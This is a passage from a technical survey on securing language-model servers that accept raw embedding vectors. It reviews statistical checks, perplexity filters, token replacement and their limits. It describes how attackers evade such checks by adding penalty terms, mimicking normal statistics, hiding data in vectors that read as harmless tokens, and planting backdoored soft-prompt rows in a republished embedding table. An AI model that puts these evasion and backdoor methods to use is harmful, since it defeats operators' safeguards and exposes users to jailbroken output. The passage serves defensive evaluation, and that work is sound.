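|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 87 | 66 |

Gemini 4 Argon had a perfect score against the weaker attackers, but the same model scored only 66% against a stronger attacker with about twice as many queries.

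### Defences that held, and what a score means

The most successful defences limit what an attack can achieve instead of trying to recognize hostile input. Nasr and colleagues did not test systems such as CaMeL, which plan their actions before reading untrusted data, because the attack could not have worked against them in most of the chosen scenarios. However, such systems suit fewer tasks.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which compares each tool call with a list of permissions. Progent cut the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They caution that their adaptive attack, which they wrote by hand and tried on one small model, may have been weak. Progent also reduced the share of tasks that the model completed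 under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trial of nine defence configurations against attackers trying to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked replies before users saw them, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

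Even this result covers only the attacks that someone tried, whereas O'Connor's soundness proof for the CBCL parser covers every possible input, although it guarantees only that accepted messages follow the grammar. If the 15,000 attacks were independent random draws from all future attacks, one could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 5,000 future attacks would succeed. But attackers choose their inputs deliberately and can repeat any attack that works. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to find only one way through, while a defender must show that none exists.

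### Can a costly attack be deterrent enough?

Defenders can reply that a check doesn't need to stop every attack if it makes attacks take much more computation. Jain and colleagues propose limiting how many times an attacker can evaluate the model in tests, and argue that a defence is valuable if it greatly raises the number of evaluations needed. Athalye and colleagues object that a model is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues accept that requiring a lot of computation can provide real security, but not if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can do the work in a day.

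*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns software that detects network intrusions, cites earlier researchers who found no concrete evidence that a real intruder had ever used gradients to avoid detection. That finding may not apply to open language models, because anyone can download them, while intruders can't normally obtain a detector's weights or query it freely.

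Deterrence is most plausible against the vector attacker, who doesn't have the model's weights and must send every guess to the server. The operator can charge for each guess, limit how many are allowed and look for repeated attempts. Soft prompts made on other models rarely transfer, so this protection lasts as long as the model stays private.

The argument is weaker against the text-and-image attacker. Gradient-guided token attacks take a lot of compute, but Nasr and colleagues' search often needed only a few dozen queries. An attacker who has a public encoder and language model can also optimize an image offline.

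The white-box attacker is the hardest to deter, because they can run the whole search on their own machine and send the server only the finished vectors. Schwinn and colleagues needed about nine iterations to get a compliant opening. If a check multiplied that number by 1,000, the attack would take about 9,000 iterations. By comparison, a standard token attack uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, according to Nasr and colleagues, and researchers run it routinely. An attacker who finds universal vectors needs to search only once and can use them for many requests.

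### Questions for any proposed embedding check

The designers of a check on embeddings should be able to answer four questions about their evaluation.

1. What did the attacker know? If the server runs a public model, the test should include an attacker with the model's weights. It should also include one who has the parameters of the check, unless the operator has a credible way to keep them secret.
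2. How many queries did the attacker have? One success rate is not enough, because the rate usually rises with the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, in which prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Designers should count queries to the server separately from those an attacker can make on a private copy.
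3. How many legitimate inputs did the check reject at the same threshold? Jain and colleagues' perplexity filter flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. With PIGuard in place, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its tasks, down from 74%. For embeddings, the legitimate inputs in the test should include honest soft prompts and vectors from specialized models.
4. Was the check itself a target of the optimization? The attack should include the check in its objective, with several penalty weights and with stand-ins or averaging where gradients fail. It also has to be an attack that works when the check is switched off. The developers of *RAISED* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, ran an adaptive attack that made no progress against most of the configurations they tried. They left the result out of their claims, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

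## Can unusual vectors be rejected by their statistics?

A distribution check rejects vectors that are statistically unlike known legitimate ones. In their early attacks on embeddings in 2023, Schwinn and colleagues set no limit on how far their vectors could move during the search, and the resulting vectors lay outside the usual range and matched no words. A server could catch many such vectors with simple arithmetic, but it might not catch an attacker who stays within the usual range. Honest clients also send vectors that match no words, so rejecting all such vectors would block legitimate input.

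### Five tests

Let x be a vector of *d* numbers, and let e₁, e₂, … be the rows of the embedding table. The simplest test measures the vector's length,

‖x‖ = √(x₁² + … + x_d²),

and rejects x if the result is outside a set range. Table rows tend to be short. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, give an average length of 1.09 for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.38 for Qwen3 8B. NVIDIA's random vectors of 4,096 numbers have lengths close to √4096 = 64, so a server that expected text would reject all ten.

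A second test measures the distance to the nearest table row,

minⱼ ‖x − eⱼ‖,

which is large for vectors like Schwinn and colleagues'. For ordinary text it is always zero, so a text-only service can insist on zero and use the table set T as its definition. A threshold above zero is useful only if some legitimate vectors are not table rows. Researchers often report the cosine, (x · e)/(‖x‖‖e‖), instead of the distance. It is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, whatever their lengths.

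The Mahalanobis distance also takes account of how the reference data varies. If μ is the mean of the data and Σ its covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together, the distance is

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Suppose the data has two uncorrelated coordinates with mean 0 and standard deviations of 10 and 1. The points (10, 0) and (0, 10) are both at an ordinary distance of 10 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 10. The test therefore catches vectors of normal length that point in an unusual direction. *Trust The Typical* (2026) compared the two distances on 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, using one vector for each whole text, and found that the Mahalanobis distance separated the safe texts from the toxic ones far better. However, Σ has no inverse when it is estimated from fewer than 4,097 reference vectors of 4,096 numbers each, so an operator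 with a few hundred legitimate soft prompts would have to use an approximation.

A learned density can describe data that forms several clusters. One simple version compares x with N stored legitimate vectors s₁, …, s_N and computes

p(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ exp(−‖x − sᵢ‖²/σ²),

where σ sets how close counts as close. The server rejects x if the score is below a threshold. This catches vectors in the gaps between clusters, which a single mean and covariance would miss. But a high density does not always mean a typical vector. Under the distribution that produced NVIDIA's noise, the density is highest at the zero vector, although nearly every sample has a length close to 64.

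Text has a test of its own, perplexity. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula for a text of *n* tokens w₁, …, wₙ as

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log Pr(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)).

If a language model gives each of four tokens a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. If one token instead has a probability of 1/10,000, the perplexity rises to 56. In a text of 100 tokens, the same unlikely token would raise it only to 10.7, so some filters calculate perplexity over short windows. This calculation doesn't apply to embeddings, because a language model assigns probabilities to tokens and not to the vectors it receives. The nearest equivalent is a density fitted to whole sequences of vectors.

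### Legitimate vectors that look nothing like text

All these tests compare an input with reference data, and a server that accepts images can't use text alone as its reference. Li and colleagues measured the vectors that four open multimodal models pass to their language models.

| Model | Average length, image vectors | Average length, text vectors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.96 | 1.08 | 37 |
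| Qwen-2.5-VL | 56.88 | 0.86 | 66 |
| KimiVL | 4.78 | 0.85 | 5.6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 4.58 | 0.80 | 5.7 |

The lengths of LLaVA-1.5's image vectors also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 45.58. A random vector of length 64 is about half a standard deviation above their average length, so a length test that accepts these image vectors would accept NVIDIA's noise too.

Image vectors also differ from text in direction. According to *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), the highest cosine similarity between an image vector and any word embedding is about 0.1 for most parts of an image. For a random vector of 4,096 numbers and an embedding table of 128,256 rows, the highest would be about 0.07 if the rows pointed in unrelated directions. A threshold between 0.07 and 0.1 could barely separate noise from images, and an attacker could pass it by adding a small component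 along some table row to each vector.

Results for speech are similar. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) describes speech adapters, each a single trained matrix with some rescaling, that turn a speech encoder's output into embeddings for a language model. With the best adapter, Gemma 3 4B got about 3% of words wrong when transcribing clear recordings. The median cosine between these working speech vectors and their nearest row in the token embedding table was between 0.11 and 0.14, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 between a token's row and its nearest neighbour. Length did not reliably distinguish the speech vectors from token embeddings, since they were 1.02 to 1.12 times as long as the average token on the Gemma models but nearly 13 times as long on Qwen2.5.

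In one experiment, a server using the nearest-row test would have accepted broken vectors and rejected working ones. The researchers moved speech vectors from one language model to another with maps fitted to the two models' tables. With one kind of map, the vectors ended up about as close to table rows as real tokens are to each other, with median cosines of 0.42 to 0.63. But the second model could not use them, and every recording came out with at least half as many errors as words.

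Soft prompts are spread even more widely. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) compared trained soft-prompt vectors with the token embeddings they started from in six models. The median cosine similarity was only 0.25 to 0.34 in five of the models, but 0.999 in the sixth, GPT-OSS.

For images, a more suitable reference than the embedding table would be contextual vectors, which are the model's representations of words inside a sentence. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) described image vectors by their nearest table rows, and a language model acting as judge found that the description fitted the image for only 32% of them. Comparing the image vectors with contextual vectors instead raised the figure to 68%. However, a vector can have a clear meaning and still be part of an attack.

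The operator could also keep separate references for text, images, speech and soft prompts. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a prompt filter, does something similar with two categories, safe and unsafe. It measures an input's Mahalanobis distance to the mean of each category and flags the input if both distances are too large. For embeddings, the number of categories would grow quickly. In the speech experiments, vectors from the two encoders formed separate groups, and even two adapters for the same encoder gave noticeably different vectors when trained with different optimizers. A server would need a new reference for each encoder and adapter, and an attacker could submit hostile vectors under whichever category had the loosest limits.

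### How much freedom do the thresholds remove?

Suppose a server receives ten vectors of 4,096 numbers each and computes four scores for each vector: its length, its distance to the nearest row of the embedding table, its Mahalanobis distance and its density. The server then has 40 scores to check against thresholds, but the input has 40,960 coordinates. A legitimate prompt normally passes every check by some margin, so it still passes after a small change to any coordinate.

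Suppose the server is much stricter and requires all 40 scores to keep exactly the values they had for the honest prompt. For small changes, each score rules out movement in one direction. An attacker can still move in 40,920 of the 40,960 independent directions, or 99.9%.

Larger movements are possible too. If we add a perpendicular vector 1.5 times as long to a table row, the cosine between the result and the original row is 1/√(1 + 1.5²) ≈ 0.55, about the same as between a real token and its nearest neighbour. There are 4,095 independent perpendicular directions, and rescaling the result to the length of a normal row doesn't change the cosine.

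Thresholds can still exclude nearly all vectors by volume, just as a tight limit on vector length excludes nearly all random noise. This stops senders who choose vectors blindly, but a gradient search can start from a legitimate prompt, which passes every threshold, and explore tens of thousands of directions from there.

An exact rule about structure restricts an attacker far more than a threshold does. Whisper-Small, one of the encoders in the speech experiments, produces vectors of 768 numbers, so the outputs of a single-matrix adapter can span at most 769 of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2 2B. A server that knew the adapter could reject any vector outside that subspace, allowing for rounding errors. This would leave an attacker at most 769 dimensions per vector instead of 2,304, but it would also reject honest vectors from every other source.

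### What happened to detectors for images

The strongest evidence on statistical tests comes from image classifiers. Several of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated relied on the statistics of an image or of the classifier's response to it.

One was a density test like the formula above. On handwritten digits, it detected attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Attacks designed to pass it succeeded, but needed nearly twice as much distortion, enough for people to begin to notice. On small colour photographs, the test failed even against attacks not designed to evade it. 80% of the altered images had a higher density score than the originals, meaning they were more typical by this measure.

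Another test compared whole sets of images, which is easier because small differences can add up. The tester receives one set known to be unaltered and a second that is either all unaltered or all altered, and has to decide which the second is. The test could not detect a set of 100 altered digits or a set of 10,000 altered photographs.

A third detector relied on a quirk of its data set. Altered digits had unusual values in components where unaltered digits had almost none. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border of the pictures, which is nearly always blank in unaltered digits but where the attack had left faint marks. An attacker could remove the difference by leaving the border alone. They concluded that there were "no known intrinsic properties that differentiate adversarial examples from regular images".

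These results are from 2017 and concern small classifiers, so they don't prove that the same tests fail on embeddings. Attacking through embeddings is easier in that nobody looks at the vectors, so the changes needn't be invisible, but harder in that the attacker wants a complete harmful reply, not just a wrong label.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as resistance

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting altered inputs is closely linked to classifying them correctly, although detection may seem easier.

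In the proof, a detector is a classifier that can also answer "reject". It is robust at distance ε if it labels an honest input x correctly and, for every altered version within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. Tramèr turns this detector into an ordinary classifier, which must always give a label and is robust at half the distance. Let z be an input that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from x. The classifier works as follows:

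1. It runs the detector on z. If the detector gives a label, the classifier returns it.
2. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches all points within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that point.

The search always succeeds because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. The search may find another point first, but every point it checks is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. Within that distance, the detector either rejects a point or labels it correctly, so any label the search finds is correct.

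Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender sends each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors in each group of three but can correct only one.

The search in step 2 would take far too long for a neural network, so nobody can use this classifier in practice. It is still useful for checking whether a detector's results are believable. The construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits the robustness of classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A detector that implies a classifier far better than any known one is therefore either a major breakthrough or weaker than its designers think.

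Tramèr applied this reasoning to 14 published detectors, and the results of 12 implied classifiers much better than the best available then. The results reported for one detector, which used Mahalanobis distances on a network's features (Lee and colleagues, 2018), implied a classifier that would be right on 81% of images under attack, while the best real one was right on 59%. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. Where researchers had proved their figures mathematically, the results for detection and classification matched closely. One detector was provably right on 37% of images, and a classifier was provably right on 39% at half the distance.

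The theorem covers only part of the problem with embeddings, because it assumes that each attack stays near a legitimate input, and an attacker who builds vectors from scratch doesn't start from one. The theorem better fits attacks like Dubey and colleagues', which made small random changes to the embeddings of an ordinary prompt. If "refuse" is the correct label for a harmful request, a check that reliably caught every such change within some distance would imply a way to make the model refuse reliably within half that distance, given unlimited computation. Developers have been trying for years to make models refuse reliably, so any claim that a simple statistical test achieves the equivalent deserves suspicion.

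### Perplexity filters and fluent attacks

Perplexity filters worked well against the attacks they were designed for. Early token-based attacks added near-gibberish strings to a request, and Jain and colleagues tested two filters against them, one that checked the whole prompt and one that checked short windows of it. Both filters caught every such prompt in their test, but they also let through every harmful request in plain English because they detect signs of optimization, not harm.

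Adding a small perplexity penalty to the attack's objective got prompts past the whole-prompt filter almost every time, but it worked less reliably against the windowed one. Other attackers produced fluent text from the start. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three such methods that evade the filter.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity detector on 3,000 records of fluent attacks. The detector flagged none of them at any of five thresholds, including the 346 that succeeded. The paper attributes this to how people deploy the detector, not to its design, because it still catches the gibberish it was built to catch. Similarly, a length or distance test on embeddings could stop the first unconstrained attacks but miss later ones designed with the test in mind.

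### False rejections in a million requests

Recent papers report excellent results on known attacks for detectors that examine images and text together. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest input. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of at least 0.9997 for each of five attacks on LLaVA. In *SelfGuard*, Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a detector without real attacks. They altered honest pairs of images and text in three ways, such as mismatching them, and taught the detector to score how far an input departs from normal. It reached an AUROC of 0.97 on three standard sets of attacks.

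In a second test, Jing and colleagues gave SelfGuard harmless but unusual requests, such as very long questions or ones written to a template. At a threshold that caught 99% of attacks, SelfGuard rejected 20% of these harmless requests, and the other detectors rejected 27 to 40%. Jing and colleagues leave for future work attacks designed to evade the detector. SelfGuard also needs the original image and text, so a server that receives only embeddings could not run it.

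Even a much lower error rate causes trouble when a service handles many requests. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them attacks, and its check catches 99% of attacks and rejects 1% of honest requests.

- It catches 99 attacks.
- It rejects 1% of 999,900 honest requests, or 9,999.
- Of the 10,098 requests it rejects, about one in 102 is an attack.

For even half of its rejections to be correct, the check could reject only about one honest request in 10,000. Carlini and Wagner recommend that designers report how many attacks a detector catches when it rejects 1% of honest inputs, but at that rate a busy service would still reject many honest requests.

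Checking every vector separately makes it more likely that a legitimate image will be rejected. LLaVA-1.5 turns an image into 576 vectors. If a test wrongly rejects one legitimate vector in 1,000, and the errors are independent, a legitimate image passes with probability 0.999⁵⁷⁶ ≈ 0.56, so the server would reject 44% of legitimate images. Rejecting only 1% would require an error rate of at most about one in 57,000 vectors. Errors probably cluster within images, which would lower the number of rejected images. The server could also score the image as a whole, but then a few adversarial vectors might go unnoticed among hundreds of normal ones.

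### The argument from intrusion detection

Security researchers had this debate earlier about intrusion detection systems. Some of these systems learn the normal sequence of a program's system calls (its requests to the operating system) and raise an alarm when the sequence looks unusual. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto introduced the mimicry attack, which hides an intrusion within behaviour that the monitor classifies as normal, and used it to defeat one published system.

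Sassaman and colleagues argued in 2011, as part of their case for LangSec, that an attacker can keep a system "within some epsilon" of its normal patterns while making calls of the attacker's choosing. This description applies almost literally to embeddings, because epsilon can be a distance between vectors.

They also argued that a monitor has to interpret input as its target does, at least in the respects an attacker might exploit. A monitor that interprets input differently will miss attacks and may add exploitable bugs. For complex programs, showing that the two interpretations agree can be undecidable. A more elaborate monitor doesn't help, because it is harder to compare with the program it guards. They conceded that a monitor may at first help against well-known exploits, but it leaves the cause of the insecurity in place.

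The statistical tests fall far short of that requirement. They reduce a vector to a few scores, but the model's reply depends on billions of learned weights, so two vectors with the same scores can produce completely different replies. Monitors that read a model's internal activations do use the model's own computation, but *Revisiting JBShield* describes adaptive inputs that have made these monitors less reliable too.

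### What the tests are good for

The tests take little compute compared with running the model. Llama 3.1 8B does roughly eight billion multiplications for each position in its input. Measuring a vector's length takes 4,096, and computing a Mahalanobis distance takes about 17 million, or 0.2% of the model's work, so a server could run both on every request with little slowdown. Comparing a vector with all 128,256 rows of the embedding table takes about 525 million, or 7%.

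Statistical checks are also good at catching accidents, because accidental errors aren't designed to look normal. *Are All Models Multimodal?* shows how much damage a scaling error can do. The researchers replaced the rows of 82,663 tokens in Gemma 3 4B's table with converted rows from Qwen3 4B. These tokens made up at least 79% of the test text. With the converted rows set to Gemma's average length, the model answered 77% of questions correctly on a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, compared with 79% for the original. When the researchers set the lengths to one, about 2% of the normal value, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. A client could make this mistake by forgetting a scale factor, and a length test would catch it.

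Some accidental errors are harder to detect. In another version of the experiment, the researchers converted the rows with a pure rotation. The vectors had the right lengths, and about 98% of the tokens they checked were closest to the correct row, but accuracy was only 52 to 56%. These vectors would probably pass both the length test and the nearest-row test.

A check can at least make deliberate attacks harder. The most effective of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and looked for disagreement. Attacks on photographs needed about five times as much distortion to pass it, though people still couldn't see the changes. The added difficulty matters most against the vector attacker, who can't measure the check's score privately.

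A server can also look for patterns across many requests. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) applies distribution tests to a window of traffic to catch clients trying to copy a model by sending many ordinary-looking questions. The same approach might reveal a client searching for a hostile vector by trial and error, because the search produces many similar requests. It would not reveal a white-box attacker, who can search offline.

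## Does moving each vector to the nearest token make it safe?

A server that receives an unfamiliar vector can *project* it onto the embedding table by finding the closest row. The server can use the result in two ways. In *token reading*, a person or a filter reads the nearest tokens, but the model still receives the client's original vectors, so the client can hide almost anything in them. In *token replacement*, the server gives the model the embeddings of the nearest tokens instead. This removes whatever the client has hidden, but it also destroys legitimate inputs that were never text.

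### Three tokens on a plane

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, each with an embedding of two numbers, with "cat" at (0, 0), "dog" at (4, 0) and "fish" at (0, 4). In the drawing below, capital letters mark the embeddings. Small letters mark points whose nearest token is cat (c), dog (d) or fish (f), and lines mark points equally far from two tokens.

```
y
5   f  f  f  f  f  /
4   F  f  f  f  /  d
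3   f  f  f  /  d  d
2   -  -  +  d  d  d
1   c  c  |  d  d  d
0   C  c  |  d  D  d

    0  1  2  3  4  5   x
```

If a client sends (1, 1.5), the nearest token is "cat". With token reading, the log records "cat", but the model computes on (1, 1.5). The log entry would be the same if the client sent (0.3, −1) or even (−100, −100), because the region around "cat" extends without limit to the left and downwards.

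With token replacement, the model receives (0, 0) in all three cases. The client's choice of a point within the region no longer has any effect, so the model's input matches the log exactly.

In a real model, the hidden part is much larger. An embedding of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits, and the name of its nearest token gives at most 17 bits of information about it.

### What token reading misses

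Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how far a soft prompt's nearest tokens can differ from what it does. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, on five text classification tasks. During training they also pulled each soft prompt towards a text that had nothing to do with the task, by minimizing

L(v) + γ‖v − t‖²/n over all v,

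where L is the loss on the task, *t* holds the embeddings of the unrelated text, *n* is its length in tokens and γ sets how strong the pull is. This is the same penalty form that attackers use to get past a check. The 62 unrelated texts were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences.

| Task | Accuracy, no target text (%) | Accuracy, unrelated target text (%) | Word overlap with that text (%) |
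|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

On the first four tasks, the nearest tokens matched the unrelated text almost completely, and the soft prompts lost at most 2% of their accuracy. One prompt sorted news stories by topic, but its nearest tokens formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another graded film reviews, but its nearest tokens formed a line of computer code. When Khashabi and colleagues used a true description of the task as the target text, the average loss was about the same, roughly 1.5%. The nearest tokens therefore told a reader almost nothing about what a prompt did.

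Very short prompts were harder to disguise. The overlap stayed below 60% with four tokens but was nearly perfect with 14 or more. Prompts were easier to disguise in larger models. The loss of accuracy on film reviews fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

Khashabi and colleagues also proved that infinitely many vectors have the same nearest token. Let *r* be half the distance from a token's embedding to the closest other embedding. Any vector less than *r* from the token is more than *r* from every other token, so it projects to this one. In the drawing, *r* is 2 for "cat", so every point less than 2 from "cat" projects to it. The proof works for any distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. In their experiments, they instead chose the token with the highest dot product, which doesn't obey it, but a second proof covers all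 except a negligible share of possible projection rules.

Sorting film reviews with GPT-2 is a modest task, but *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models* (Roopa and Roopa, 2026) provides more recent evidence from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The paper tested a way to hide a user's wording from the company that runs the model. The user's computer looks up the embeddings and passes them through a small network trained to turn each vector away from its original direction while preserving the model's answers. On 1,490 multiple-choice questions, token reading got 30.1% of the content tokens wrong, averaged over prompts. The model's accuracy fell only from 82.3% to 80.7%, so it could still use vectors that a filter would have misread.

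Answers also changed when the nearest tokens did not. Roopa and Roopa could weaken the transform by moving each vector only part of the way. At half strength, every vector was still closest to its original token, so reading the nearest tokens would have shown no change. Yet of the 1,226 questions the model had answered correctly, it now got 33 wrong. Most of these were probably close decisions, because at full strength the transform spoiled 29 of the 73 answers that the model had barely preferred to the alternatives, but only 3 of the 597 that it had strongly preferred. A small accidental shift can change a close decision, and the soft prompts of 2021 show what someone can do by choosing the shift deliberately.

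### Recovering text after a known transform

The transform hid very little from someone who had studied it. In a separate test on 96 short prompts, token reading missed 59.7% of the content tokens, but Roopa and Roopa recovered all 2,794 of them.

1. They ran the transform on prompts of their own and subtracted the original embeddings from the results, which gave the shift for each vector.
2. They found the 64 directions that accounted for most of these shifts.
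3. They removed those 64 directions from the vectors they wanted to read, then looked up the nearest tokens.

The third step replaces a vector *z* with z − UUᵀz, where U is a matrix whose 64 columns are these directions, perpendicular to each other and of length one. This works because the transform is designed to confine every shift to at most 1,024 of the 5,120 dimensions, which leaves the original embedding unchanged in the others. The attacker doesn't need the victim's copy of the transform. Using directions measured on one trained copy, the researchers recovered every token from another in all 42 pairs they tried. They ran these tests with the transform's random noise switched off, and an attacker who can't run any copy on chosen inputs might do worse.

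This suggests that a server could recover text from altered vectors if it knew what process had altered them. An operator who supported one transform could measure its shifts in the same way and run a filter on the recovered text. But a soft prompt found by gradient descent may have no original text, and the operator has no examples from which to learn which directions to remove. A hostile client could also skip the transform and send vectors designed to produce harmless recovered text. The filter's result would be reliable only if the server embedded the recovered text and gave the model those embeddings instead of the client's vectors, which is token replacement again.

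### How to replace vectors with tokens

For each incoming vector *x*, the server has to find the row eⱼ with the smallest value of

‖x − eⱼ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2x·eⱼ + ‖eⱼ‖².

The first term is the same for every row, and the server can calculate the last term in advance, which leaves one dot product per row. Qwen3.8-27B has 248,320 rows of 5,120 numbers, so a search takes about 1.27 billion multiplications, or 5% of what the model does for each position. Most honest text clients will send exact rows, so the server can look for an exact match first and search the whole table only if that fails.

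Ranking the rows by dot product alone can wrongly replace a correctly embedded token with a different one. Suppose two tokens have the embeddings (1, 0) and (2, 0). The first has a dot product of 1 with itself but 2 with the second, so the server would replace the first token with the second.

The server also needs to allow for rounding. Converting a number to bfloat16 changes it by at most 1/256 of its size, so the vector moves by at most 0.4% of its length. Tokens are usually much further apart. In the speech experiments described earlier, the typical cosine between a token and its nearest neighbour was 0.55 to 0.63, which for vectors of equal length is a distance of about 0.9 times their length. A rounding error would have to be about 100 times larger to reach another token's region. Some token vectors may be unusually close together, but an operator can find them once, before the service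 starts.

A sensible rule would replace a vector with the nearest row of the embedding matrix if it lies within, say, 1% of that row, and reject it otherwise. A server that replaced every vector would turn noise or an encoded photograph into arbitrary tokens, and the client would receive a confident answer based on those tokens. Rejection also follows LangSec's advice not to repair invalid input.

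Filters also have to run after the server replaces each vector with the nearest token. If the server looked for forged role markers before that, it would miss a slightly altered copy of a marker, and the replacement would then turn that copy into a genuine one.

### Attacks that survive

After token replacement, a vector attacker can do only what a text attacker can do, and text attackers can still do a lot.

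*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2026) tested both kinds of attack on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. When the attack could set the embeddings freely, it succeeded on 95.3% of harmful requests. The token attack searched in the same continuous space but moved each added vector to its nearest token before every pass through the model, so the search took account of the replacement. It still succeeded on 57.1% of requests. The comparison is rough because the token attack could add 60 tokens to each request and had up to ten tries, and because people judged its results while a language model judged the other attack's.

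A stronger text attack closes the gap. *Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to rewrite harmful requests until the target complied. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on two unprotected models. The first two columns average the verdicts of four automated judges, and the last uses only the strictest judge, which counted a reply only if it contained usable harmful detail.

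| Model | Optimized embeddings | Rewritten text | Rewritten text, strictest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.0 | 84.9 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 77.3 | 60.0 |

Text attacks succeeded more often than vector attacks on both models. In some runs, the text attacker could also write the first 50 characters of the model's reply, an advantage that a server could remove. Both models are small, so these rates may not apply to the largest ones. But they show that an operator can't rely on converting inputs to tokens to make a poorly defended model safe.

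### Inputs that don't survive

Replacing each vector with the nearest token damages the input of clients who have a reason to send vectors. It is harmless to clients who send embedded text, but they could send token IDs instead.

- *Soft prompts* lose the part that training added. The news classifier that read as an instruction about two facts would become that instruction and stop sorting news.
- *Images* lose nearly everything. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the tokens nearest to LLaVA-1.5's 576 vectors can carry at most about 8,600 of an image's 2.7 million bits.
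- *Compressed contexts* shrink to one token per vector, however much text each vector held.
- *Privacy transforms* like Roopa and Roopa's would have many of their tokens misread, and the model would receive the misreadings.

### A poisoned table

Token replacement also relies on the embedding table being trustworthy. *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* (Yang, Backes and colleagues, 2024) shows how someone who republishes an open model can train a hostile soft prompt of one or a few vectors, then overwrite the table rows of some rarely used tokens with those vectors. Nothing else in the model changes, and it behaves normally until those tokens appear in a prompt.

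With a hostile vector trained on just ten examples, Vicuna 7B, an open model from 2023, produced the attacker's chosen sentence in reply to 999 of 1,000 test inputs containing the trigger. With a different hostile vector, it refused only 4 of 100 harmful questions. The attacker can pick the trigger tokens after training the vectors and give the same vector to several tokens.

A server that replaced every input vector with the nearest row of such a table would deliver the hostile vector exactly as the attacker intended, and would restore slightly damaged copies of it. The operator can prevent this by comparing a hash of the whole table with one from the model's original developer, although legitimate fine-tuning may also have changed the table.

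### Boxes, balls and hulls

An operator who finds token replacement too strict might let vectors differ from the token embeddings by a limited amount. Three shapes are common for the allowed set.

A *box* limits each number in the vector separately, usually to a multiple of that coordinate's spread in the embedding table. Clipping moves any number outside the box to its edge. *Continuous Embedding Attacks via Clipped Inputs in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2024) used clipping to help the attacker, because long searches on LLaMA 7B tended to produce vectors that made the model repeat itself. Clipping kept the vectors in a range the model could handle. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded after 1,000 steps.

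| Vectors the attacker controls | No clipping | Within 5 times the spread | Within 7 times | Within 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 8 | 63 | 85 |
| 40 | 62 | 83 | 82 | 62 |
| 100 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 45 |

Only the tightest box weakened the attack much, and only when the attacker had a single vector. An attacker with 40 vectors who stopped after 100 steps scored 82% with the tightest box and 83% with no box. Since a prompt-embeddings API accepts hundreds of vectors, such a box would offer little protection.

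A *ball* of radius ε around a token contains every vector within that distance of the token's embedding. Suppose ε is 5% of the embedding's length. Changing each number in the embedding by up to 5% of its own size keeps the vector inside the ball, and bfloat16 has at least 13 values in that range for each nonzero number. The sender can therefore encode more than 15,000 bits in a vector of 4,096 numbers, about 900 times as many as in a token. Reading the vector as its nearest token would normally show no change.

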